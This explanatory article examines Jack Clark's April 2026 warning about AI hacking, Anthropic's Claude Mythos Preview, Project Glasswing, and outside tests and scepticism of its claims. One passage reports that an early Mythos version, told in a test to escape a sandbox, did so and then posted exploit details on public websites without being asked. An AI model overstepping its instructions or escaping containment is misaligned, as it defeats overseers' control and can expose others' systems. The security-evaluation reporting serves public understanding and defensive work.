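# Jack Clark's April 2026 warning that the world must get ready for AI hacking

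## What did Jack Clark say in April 2026?

On 13 April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, told a conference in Washington that the world would have to get ready for more powerful AI systems, including ones that are very good at breaking into software. Six days earlier Anthropic had announced one such system, Claude Mythos Preview, and given access only to selected organisations. Clark expected other companies to have equally capable systems within months, and said Chinese models that anyone can download would follow.

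Anthropic makes the Claude series of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic reported in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Project Glasswing is also a programme that gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations early access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their own products.

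Clark came to AI from journalism. According to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a profile on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he studied English literature and creative writing, then wrote about data centres and supercomputers for the technology press before joining Bloomberg in 2014. Two years later he left for OpenAI, which was less than a year old. He and several colleagues quit at the end of 2020 over how open the company should be with its models, and they founded Anthropic. So he had dealt with the question of who should have access to powerful models well before 2026.

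On 11 March, a month before the talk, Anthropic made Clark its head of public benefit, in charge of a new Anthropic Institute, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Anthropic said the institute included the Frontier Red Team, the researchers who test the limits of its models' abilities and who wrote the technical report on Mythos Preview. So Clark was presenting his own staff's findings, and he also owned part of the company that hoped to sell the model.

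Clark spoke at Semafor World Economy, a conference that the news company Semafor held from 13 to 17 April, in the week of the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Semafor had promised more than 450 chief executives and government leaders. Clark's session was titled "Building Intelligent Enterprises". In an account on Legal Tech Monitor, a commentator wrote that he discussed unemployment among young workers, new taxes on AI companies and the value of long walks, but did not mention his forecast about rival and Chinese models. The forecast takes up three sentences in the fullest published quotation.

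### The terms, with a shop as the example

Suppose a small shop sells shoes online using software that thousands of other shops also use. The software contains a mistake that would let a stranger read customers' orders. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow.

A thief who suspects that the order page has a weak spot still needs a working way to get the orders out, which is called an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the red team's technical report (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), calls a vulnerability "only a potential weakness". Turning a vulnerability into an exploit has traditionally taken skill and time, which slowed attackers down, as Help Net Security noted in *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can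 both find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, so the distinction matters for judging what Clark said.

The mistake is a zero-day as long as the software's developers do not know about it, and the shopkeeper has no fix to install. Once the developers find out, they can write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the shops that install it. Carlini and colleagues use the security term "N-day" for a known flaw that has not yet been widely patched. A shop that puts off its updates remains vulnerable to it.

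Suppose the thief wants an AI model to do the work. If the model is closed, the thief can use it only through its developer, who can train it to refuse, watch for misuse, ban the account or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer has published its parameters, the learned numbers that define it. The thief can run a copy on private machines and retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. The AI company can then do nothing more to protect the shop, which has to rely on its own defences, especially the patch.

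Press reports often say "open-source" when they mean "open-weight". Strictly, an open-source release requires more than the model's parameters, and Stanford University's AI research institute, Stanford HAI, notes that openness in AI can mean many things. The looser usage doesn't affect Clark's warning, because the warning depends on anyone being able to download and run the model.

### What Clark said, and why he expected it

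The fullest quotation is in Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). "This is not a special model," Clark said of Mythos. He expected other companies to have "systems just like this in a few months". Chinese open-weight models with "these capabilities" would come after those, in his words "then a year to a year and a half later". He concluded that the world would "have to get ready for more powerful systems".

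Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an audience of chief executives that Mythos Preview, the company's most talked-about product, was nothing special. His reason was how the model got its abilities. Anthropic had noticed that researchers could already coax its existing models into doing security work, and it concluded that its next very large model would have such abilities built in, "rather than ones that we need to elicit", as Clark put it. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that its skill was a by-product of general progress in writing code, reasoning and working independently.

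If that is right, the forecast about rivals more or less follows. Every leading AI company was trying to make its models better at code, so each was on the way to the same by-product, whether it wanted it or not. There was no special method that one company could have kept secret for a while. The argument does not show how many months rivals would need, though. Clark estimated that competitors were "a few months" behind, but the published quotations give no calculation for this. The extra year or more for China is the same kind of estimate.

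Others had already made the prediction, but Clark added a timetable and named a country. Anthropic had warned in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, also thought developers would probably produce more models with these capabilities, as Boak and O'Brien reported in the Associated Press story *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

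In the same session, according to Legal Tech Monitor, Clark argued that the United States must keep its export controls on computing power, and that selling it to China would give up America's advantage. Presumably, then, he did not think the timetable for China was fixed. It is unclear from the accounts whether his estimate of a year to a year and a half assumed that the controls would stay in place.

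The US Treasury secretary had already summoned the heads of American banks to discuss the risk. Clark said Anthropic was talking to the Trump administration about Mythos despite its legal dispute with the Pentagon.

### When were the Chinese models due?

Semafor, which hosted the talk, gives a different timetable from Washington Technology's. Its report, *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), says the Chinese models will arrive "within a year and a half", or by about October 2027 counting from the day of the talk. Semafor does not present that phrase as a direct quotation from Clark.

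Washington Technology reports Clark as saying "then" and "later", so the wait for the Chinese models counts from the release of the rivals' models, not from the talk. "A few months" from April 2026 is July or August. Adding a year to a year and a half gives a date roughly between July 2027 and February 2028. If "a few" means as many as six months, the latest date becomes April 2028.

Boak and O'Brien print a third version, "in a year to a year-and-a-half later". The phrase is muddled, because "in" means from the present and "later" means from some other point. Still, the small differences in wording suggest that the two newsrooms transcribed the sentence separately and both heard "later". Two direct quotations outweigh one paraphrase, so counting from the rivals' models is the better reading, though only a recording of the session would settle the matter. People often speak loosely on stage,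 and Clark may have meant a year to a year and a half from that day, which Semafor then shortened to its outer limit.

An open-weight Chinese model with these abilities that appeared before April 2027 would be early on any of these readings. One that appeared in December 2027 would be late by Semafor's version and on time by Washington Technology's. As of December 2026, no version of the deadline has passed, so it is too soon to conclude that the forecast was too alarming, although an early release could already have shown that it was too cautious.

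In October 2026, Clark put Chinese models about six months to a year behind Western ones, according to a news item on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026). If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would match it between October 2026 and April 2027, well before either date from the April talk. But the item relays another outlet's summary of an interview, and the figure is for Chinese models in general, not specifically for hacking or for models that anyone can download.

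### Did Clark mean websites?

Semafor opens its article with the warning that the world must get ready for AIs that can "exploit vulnerabilities in websites" within the next few months. The word "websites" is Semafor's and does not appear in any published quotation from Clark. Washington Technology reports that he talked about flaws in applications and operating systems, and the flaws Anthropic had publicised were mostly in operating systems and browsers.

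In the shop example, the website runs on a computer that the shop rents, while the browser and operating system run on the customer's own machine. A flaw in code that one shop wrote endangers that shop and its customers, but a flaw in a major browser endangers everyone who uses it, whichever sites they visit. Taking "websites" literally therefore understates the warning.

The word "websites" does have some basis, however. *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), ai-suka's summary of the red team's report, also lists flaws in web applications, including ways to get past a login without the password. Websites also depend on operating systems, and one of Anthropic's three published examples concerned Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It seems fairest to read "websites" as a journalist's shorthand for software in general, and to test the warning on that basis.

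Semafor's headline also narrows the warning, saying that Clark told the world to get ready for "AI hacking capabilities". In the quoted sentence, he asks it to get ready for more powerful systems, without limiting them to hacking. The headline is a reasonable gloss because the context was a hacking model, but Clark was using Mythos as an example of something broader.

### Four claims to check

Taken apart, the warning contains three statements of fact or forecast and one piece of advice.

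1. Mythos Preview really can find serious vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits. In April outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Developers had not yet patched over 99 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Tests by people outside the company count for most here, and so do the flaws that became public once patches were out.

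2. Other companies would have systems "just like this" in a few months, which means by about August 2026, or October at a stretch. Clark did not name the companies or propose a measure. Since the subject was hacking, the natural measure is performance on hacking tests and not general intelligence. He also said only that the systems would exist. A rival's model that its developer kept under restriction would bear him out as much as one on general sale.

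3. Open-weight models from China would then reach the same level. The standard is Mythos Preview as it stood in April 2026, and it stays put while Anthropic's newer models move on. A closed Chinese model would not meet Clark's description. Neither would an American open-weight one, though for the shopkeeper it would be every bit as dangerous.

4. The world has to get ready. This is advice, and events can only show whether it was sound and whether anyone took it. Clark did not predict a wave of attacks in the published quotations, so a quiet year would not by itself refute him, and a bad one would support him only if AI had a real part in it. His colleagues were more specific about what they feared. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, but they thought that the period in between "may be tumultuous". Early access for selected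 organisations was meant to let defenders start on the most important software before similar models became widely available. Getting ready, in that sense, means finding the flaws, writing the patches and having people install them before the models in the second and third claims arrive.

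## What had Claude Mythos Preview done to prompt the warning?

Anthropic published three documents about Mythos Preview on 7 April: an announcement with the main claims, a Frontier Red Team report with technical details, and the *System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's abilities and risks. All three describe a model that could, with very little help, find serious flaws in software that people use every day and write working exploits for many of them. Semafor reported that the discoveries alarmed Anthropic.

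### Thousands of flaws

The thousands of flaws in the announcement were zero-days, and the model had found them in just a few weeks. Anthropic said the model had worked "without any human steering" to find nearly all of the flaws the company could discuss.

People still chose which software to examine, set up an isolated computer and gave the model a short prompt to look for a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions and wrote a report. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. People were more involved in some of the most alarming cases. Carlini and colleagues say they worked with the model to make its browser exploits more severe, and one result was a web page that could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system.

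The figure of "thousands" rests largely on the model's own grading. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports by hand before it sent them to developers, and they had reviewed 198 by the time of the announcement. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if contractors agreed with the model as often on the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. That estimate is reasonable, but the 198 reports may not be typical, because the team picked the most severe flaws for human review.

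Most of the flaws in the report are memory errors, where a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, and automatic tools can confirm these almost perfectly. No such check exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, so people have to do more work to verify the model's reports of those.

Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the full report for some of the flaws it could not yet describe. Once the report is public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. The researchers admit that the hash proves nothing about what the report contains.

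### The published examples

The announcement describes three cases that developers had already patched.

The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many organisations use it to run firewalls. Anyone who could connect remotely to an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it repeatedly, which might bring down a company's network. The search that found the flaw took about a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

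The second flaw had been in FFmpeg for 16 years. A lot of software uses FFmpeg to read and write video, and it is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. This is good evidence that the model can find flaws that older tools miss, but the researchers did not consider this flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

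In the third case the model found several flaws in the core of Linux and combined them, so that someone who already had an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence.

Of the three, only the Linux flaws would have let a thief steal the shoe shop's orders, and the thief would already have needed an account on the shop's server.

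The technical report includes a worse case than the three in the announcement. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and wrote an exploit that would let anyone on the internet, without a password, take complete control of a server running a particular file-sharing service. No human took part after the initial request.

### Why a general model can hack

Anthropic's web page about the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, describes the model's strength in security as "a direct result" of its broader ability with code. A programmer repairing the shop's order page has to work out that it should show customers their own orders, then find where the code does something else. Someone looking for a vulnerability does much the same. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was supposed to do from what it actually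 did.

Writing an exploit is also a kind of programming. It can take many failed attempts, and the programmer has to learn from each one. A model that can work on a difficult software task for hours already has much of what this requires. The researchers add that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The model's gains on tests outside security fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Anthropic reported 93.9 per cent for Mythos Preview and 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model. On a harder version, the scores were 77.8 and 53.4 per cent. The largest gain was in mathematics, where Mythos Preview scored 97.6 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 per cent.

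That doesn't prove the hacking skill came only from general progress. Anthropic describes the training data in broad terms, so outsiders can't tell how much security material the model learned from. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, which it had not specifically trained for security work, was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities. This gives the general-progress explanation some support. But Opus 5 was still far behind the Mythos model of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities, so the two skills don't necessarily improve at the same rate, even in general-purpose models.

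Clark said Anthropic had expected the new model's abilities to be built in, Washington Technology reported. The FreeBSD flaw is a good example of what he meant. An outside security company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw with a person guiding it, while Mythos Preview exploited it without guidance.

### How much better was it than Claude Opus 4.6?

In March, the red team had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on the main tests. The first three were in the April documents, and the last two came out in May, after Clark's talk.

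| Test | What it measures | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing 1,507 known vulnerabilities from a general description, with one try at each | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Causing crashes in about a thousand open-source projects, on five levels of severity | About 250 to 275 crashes on the lowest two levels, none on the highest | 595 crashes on the lowest two levels, 10 on the highest |
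| Firefox 147 | Turning known flaws in part of the browser into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | Gaining full control of the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, using 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting 898 known flaws in widely used software, with two hours for each | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better than Opus 4.6 at finding or reproducing flaws, and far better at exploiting them. Its CyberGym score was about a quarter higher. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it caused a little over twice as many minor crashes. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

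The Firefox result is the most dramatic and needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic tested one component of the browser, without the sandbox and other defences that protect a real user. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes do not represent 181 separate ways into Firefox. When the researchers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably.

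Anthropic also had too few tests that were hard enough for the model. Mythos Preview attempted 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of security competition problems, and solved each one in all ten tries. A perfect score can't show how much further the model's abilities go, which is one reason the red team turned to real software. When the model finds a real zero-day, it also can't simply have memorised the answer from its training data.

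In another of the red team's experiments, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to choose the promising ones. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Memory may have helped the model. In a few cases it referred to exploits others had already published, although the researchers don't think this explains the results.

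The two later tests are useful because academic researchers designed them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of results. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench, which leaves an important defence switched on. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley then verified the results. ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, but its standard version switches several defences off. Even so, Mythos Preview exploited only about 17 per cent of the flaws in the way the test intended, so it was still far from able to exploit anything it was given.

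Outsiders broadly agreed that the model was an advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a "step up" over earlier models, and the research group Epoch AI judged it a major advance in exploit development.

### The decision not to release it

An early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour review before wider internal use to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. The company decided not to offer the model to the public because of the results of security tests over the following weeks.

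Anthropic says it made the decision largely because of the model's hacking ability, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, did not require it, so the company's leaders were using their own judgement.

Cheng and colleagues say they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. Finding vulnerabilities alone probably would not have prompted the warning, because Opus 4.6 was already available to the public and the red team had found serious flaws with it almost everywhere they looked.

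During testing, an early version of the model was also told, in a simulated exchange, to break out of a secure test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. The model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic says the model did not show that it could reach the company's internal systems or its own parameters.

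Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that security experts disagreed about how much the model differed from earlier ones. It also said that no major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time.

Anthropic intended to release such models to the public eventually. It planned to develop safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests, and to try them first on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November the company was offering everyone a successor called Fable, which had strong safeguards. Organisations doing security or biomedical work could apply for the Mythos version.

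### The terms of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Four were large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud-computing business. Others were the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking equipment maker Cisco, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The last two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

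The terms allowed members to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Members could examine their own products and open-source software, and test their own defences by attacking them. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, since defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. It therefore relied mainly on choosing who got access.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) they gave the model and $125 per million it produced. The credits were for Anthropic's own product, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value. If a search like the one on OpenBSD costs $20,000, $100 million in credits would cover 5,000 of them.

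The $4 million in donations went to open-source groups, whose maintainers often look after important software with little money. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could also apply for access to the model.

The shoe shop would not have qualified for the programme. It would benefit only if a member or maintainer fixed the software the shop used and the shop then installed the patch. Members agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on the lessons so far and any fixes it could disclose.

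## Was the danger exaggerated?

Nearly all the evidence available in April came from Anthropic, which had a product to sell. Some critics doubted that the model was as capable as Anthropic said, and others doubted that Anthropic was a fair judge. These doubts need separate answers, because Anthropic could have been right even though it had a reason to exaggerate.

Outsiders have since tested the model enough to settle much of the first doubt, and their results support Anthropic's claims about exploits. Mythos Preview was also very good at finding flaws, but it is much less clear that it was a big advance over models already available to the public.

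### The British government's tests

AISI has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, and it gave Mythos Preview two main kinds of test.

The first is a set of short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read it. The puzzles have four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete the expert puzzles before April 2025. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

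Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to control completely, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing power, so an attacker with more money might get further.

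The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. It got stuck on the ordinary computers in the network, so the failure doesn't show much about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. This version was already available when Clark spoke. Epoch AI identifies it as the one that Project Glasswing members received on 7 April, and says some of the early tests used an older version. The first AISI results, which many people took as the independent check on Anthropic's claims, therefore understated what the model Clark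 was talking about could do.

Neither of AISI's test ranges has anyone defending it, and both lack security tools that companies often have. The model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Many real networks are so badly defended that hackers can already get into them. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, saw this as a reason not to panic. He compared hackers with AI to bicycle thieves with better lock cutters. So many bikes have poor locks or none, he argued, that only slightly more will be stolen. The comparison suits hackers who pick the easiest targets, but it works less well for a flaw in a browser or an operating system, which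 is more like a fault in every lock of one make.

AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but AISI could not say how far, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts also guessed the lengths of many of the tasks, because AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of them.

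### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI tried to measure the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Its general method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

Epoch had to adjust some raw scores first. For example, ExploitGym's designers told Epoch that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 flaws could lead to the required result, so Epoch treated 65 per cent as a perfect score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes were 17 per cent of all the flaws, but about 27 per cent of the adjusted maximum.

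The index had risen in a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, so on the old trend a model this capable was due around November 2026. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end puts the model ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI says much of the jump came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own test, in which models try to steal digital money from the programs that hold it. Anthropic also ran the ExploitBench tests of its own models, so the index is not fully independent of the company. AISI's ranges are independent of Anthropic, and their results show the same trend.

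Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch found no public test of flaw-finding that was still hard enough for the best models, so it counted published flaws instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious ones was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

The number of flaws found may reflect how hard people looked as well as how good the model was. Project Glasswing's members had free credits from Anthropic to spend on the search, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. People who look harder find more, even with the same tools. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an older model the same code and the same budget.

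Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser allows a rough version of that comparison. Mozilla fixed 25 security bugs in January. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that Mozilla fixed about 65 a month in February and March, when it had Opus 4.6 and a purpose-built system for finding them. In April, with Mythos Preview, it fixed 423. Wiblin concludes that the search system and the new model each made a large difference.

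*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security), attributes 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview. The other 152 were still six times January's figure, so something besides the model had changed.

The essay puts more weight on a test by XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites by reading their code, and XBOW called it a major advance. This is probably the best evidence that the model was better at finding flaws as well as exploiting them, although it comes from one company's private benchmark.

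### What happened when Mythos scanned curl

The sceptics' favourite example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its maintainers estimate that at least 20 billion copies exist. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes that Anthropic's programme offered him access to the model. The access never came through, so someone else ran a scan for him and sent the report.

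The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability, and Epoch AI counts it as a fourth false alarm. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

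Defenders of the model replied that curl was one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so there was little left to find. Epoch suggested that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. The LessWrong essay made a similar argument and added that curl offers attackers fewer ways in than a browser.

That defence has not held up well. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, already a record. AISLE, a startup that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws and found six of these itself, put the final number at 18. Curl still had many flaws to find, and the Mythos scan had missed most of them.

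This was only one scan. In the comments under the LessWrong essay, the penetration tester objected that AISLE had been examining curl for months. AISLE's Stanislav Fort replied that his company found its six flaws in one pass, after the Mythos scan and on code that curl's developers had already repaired. AISLE did already know curl well, so the comparison was not quite even. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos Preview was far better than any other system at finding flaws.

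The flaws it missed were not catastrophic. Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl over the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last serious one dated from October 2023. Most of these flaws would have been little use to a model trying to steal the shoe shop's orders.

Anthropic tried again in November, when OSS-Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the team accepted five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be no problem at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. His team had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic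 doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, so the results can't be attributed to Mythos Preview in particular.

Both scans are relevant to Anthropic's estimate of thousands of serious flaws. The contractors who checked a sample for Anthropic usually agreed with the model, but curl's maintainers, who know their code far better, rejected most of the reports they received. The curl result is a good reason to be cautious about an estimate based on 198 hand-picked reports, though one unusually well-kept program can't show that the total was wrong.

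In the article where he dismissed the hype, Stenberg also wrote that all modern AI models were now good at finding security problems. He advised every project to use them before attackers did.

### Could a small, cheap model have done it?

AISLE made the more general argument that the model hardly matters. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased to eight models, most of them small models that anyone could download. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The cheapest cost 11 cents per million tokens, less than half a per cent of what Anthropic would charge for text given to Mythos Preview. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully and another explained it partly.

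Fort concluded that the real advantage lay in the surrounding software, which chooses the code to examine, checks the model's answers and throws out the bad ones. In his words, "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" would find more than a lone brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

Fort's test gave the models a lot of help. He had already picked out the faulty code, a tiny part of an operating system, and explained what it did. The question about OpenBSD also included a hint about the kind of mistake. Fort says he was not testing whether the models could find the flaws on their own.

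Fort also published a result that counts against the small models. After a reader pointed out that one of them still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, he gave six models the original and repaired versions, three times each. Every model caught the flaw in the original every time. On the repaired code, only one was right all three times, and three were wrong every time.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units that programmers divide code into, and one of them hides a serious flaw. A model that always spots the flaw but also wrongly flags one in ten of the sound functions will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and somebody has to check them all. Fort answers that the surrounding system should filter them out. That is fair, but much of the difficulty then lies in the filtering.

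Two other security companies ran tests closer to a real search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes giving whole files to models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and telling them to find the vulnerability. According to the LessWrong essay, none correctly identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. But Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 found only the FreeBSD one. On two other flaws from Anthropic's report, both models made only partial progress.

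Opus 4.6 failed in one company's test and succeeded in the other's. The main difference seems to be that Vidoc divided the code into chunks and put the model through a standard review procedure. So Fort has a point about the system, but all three companies already knew which programs contained the flaws because Anthropic had made that public. Before April, anyone could have searched OpenBSD with a public model. Wiblin wrote that others might have been able to find the flaw, but they didn't.

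### False alarms and working exploits

Several people who used Mythos Preview said it raised fewer false alarms than older tools. Stenberg said that even the report that disappointed him described about twenty bugs with "barely any" false positives. The internet company Cloudflare reported much the same. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's head of security, said the model helped experienced staff lower their rate of false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model raises fewer false alarms partly because it is good at building exploits, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

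The false-alarm rate is lower, but still not low. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with a mixture of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30 per cent of the reports were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, although the rate fell once the models had more information about the company's products. A Cisco guide to using such models warned that they were wrong often enough to make their unreviewed output "worthless". XBOW was impressed by how well the model read code, but found it less good at validating exploits and said it sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

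None of the sceptics' tests shows a cheaper model matching Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but he did not have them write an exploit and run it. He also called Anthropic's exploits "genuinely sophisticated". The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that the sceptics had not ruled out a Mythos advantage in building exploits, though they expected it to shrink.

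This was also the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The sceptics have therefore most weakened a claim that mattered less to the decision to hold the model back. They have shown that good public models could find many flaws before April, as Anthropic had already said of Opus 4.6.

If a small, free model can find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, as they argue, there is less reason to restrict Mythos Preview, but more people can already do harm. Wiblin told his critics that similar abilities in other models would call for a stronger response. Clark's warning never depended on Mythos being unique, and he said it was "not a special model".

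### Could Anthropic be trusted?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of "scare tactics" but has also said that the threat was real. His concession is more convincing than another endorsement from a Glasswing partner would be, because he is one of the company's most prominent critics.

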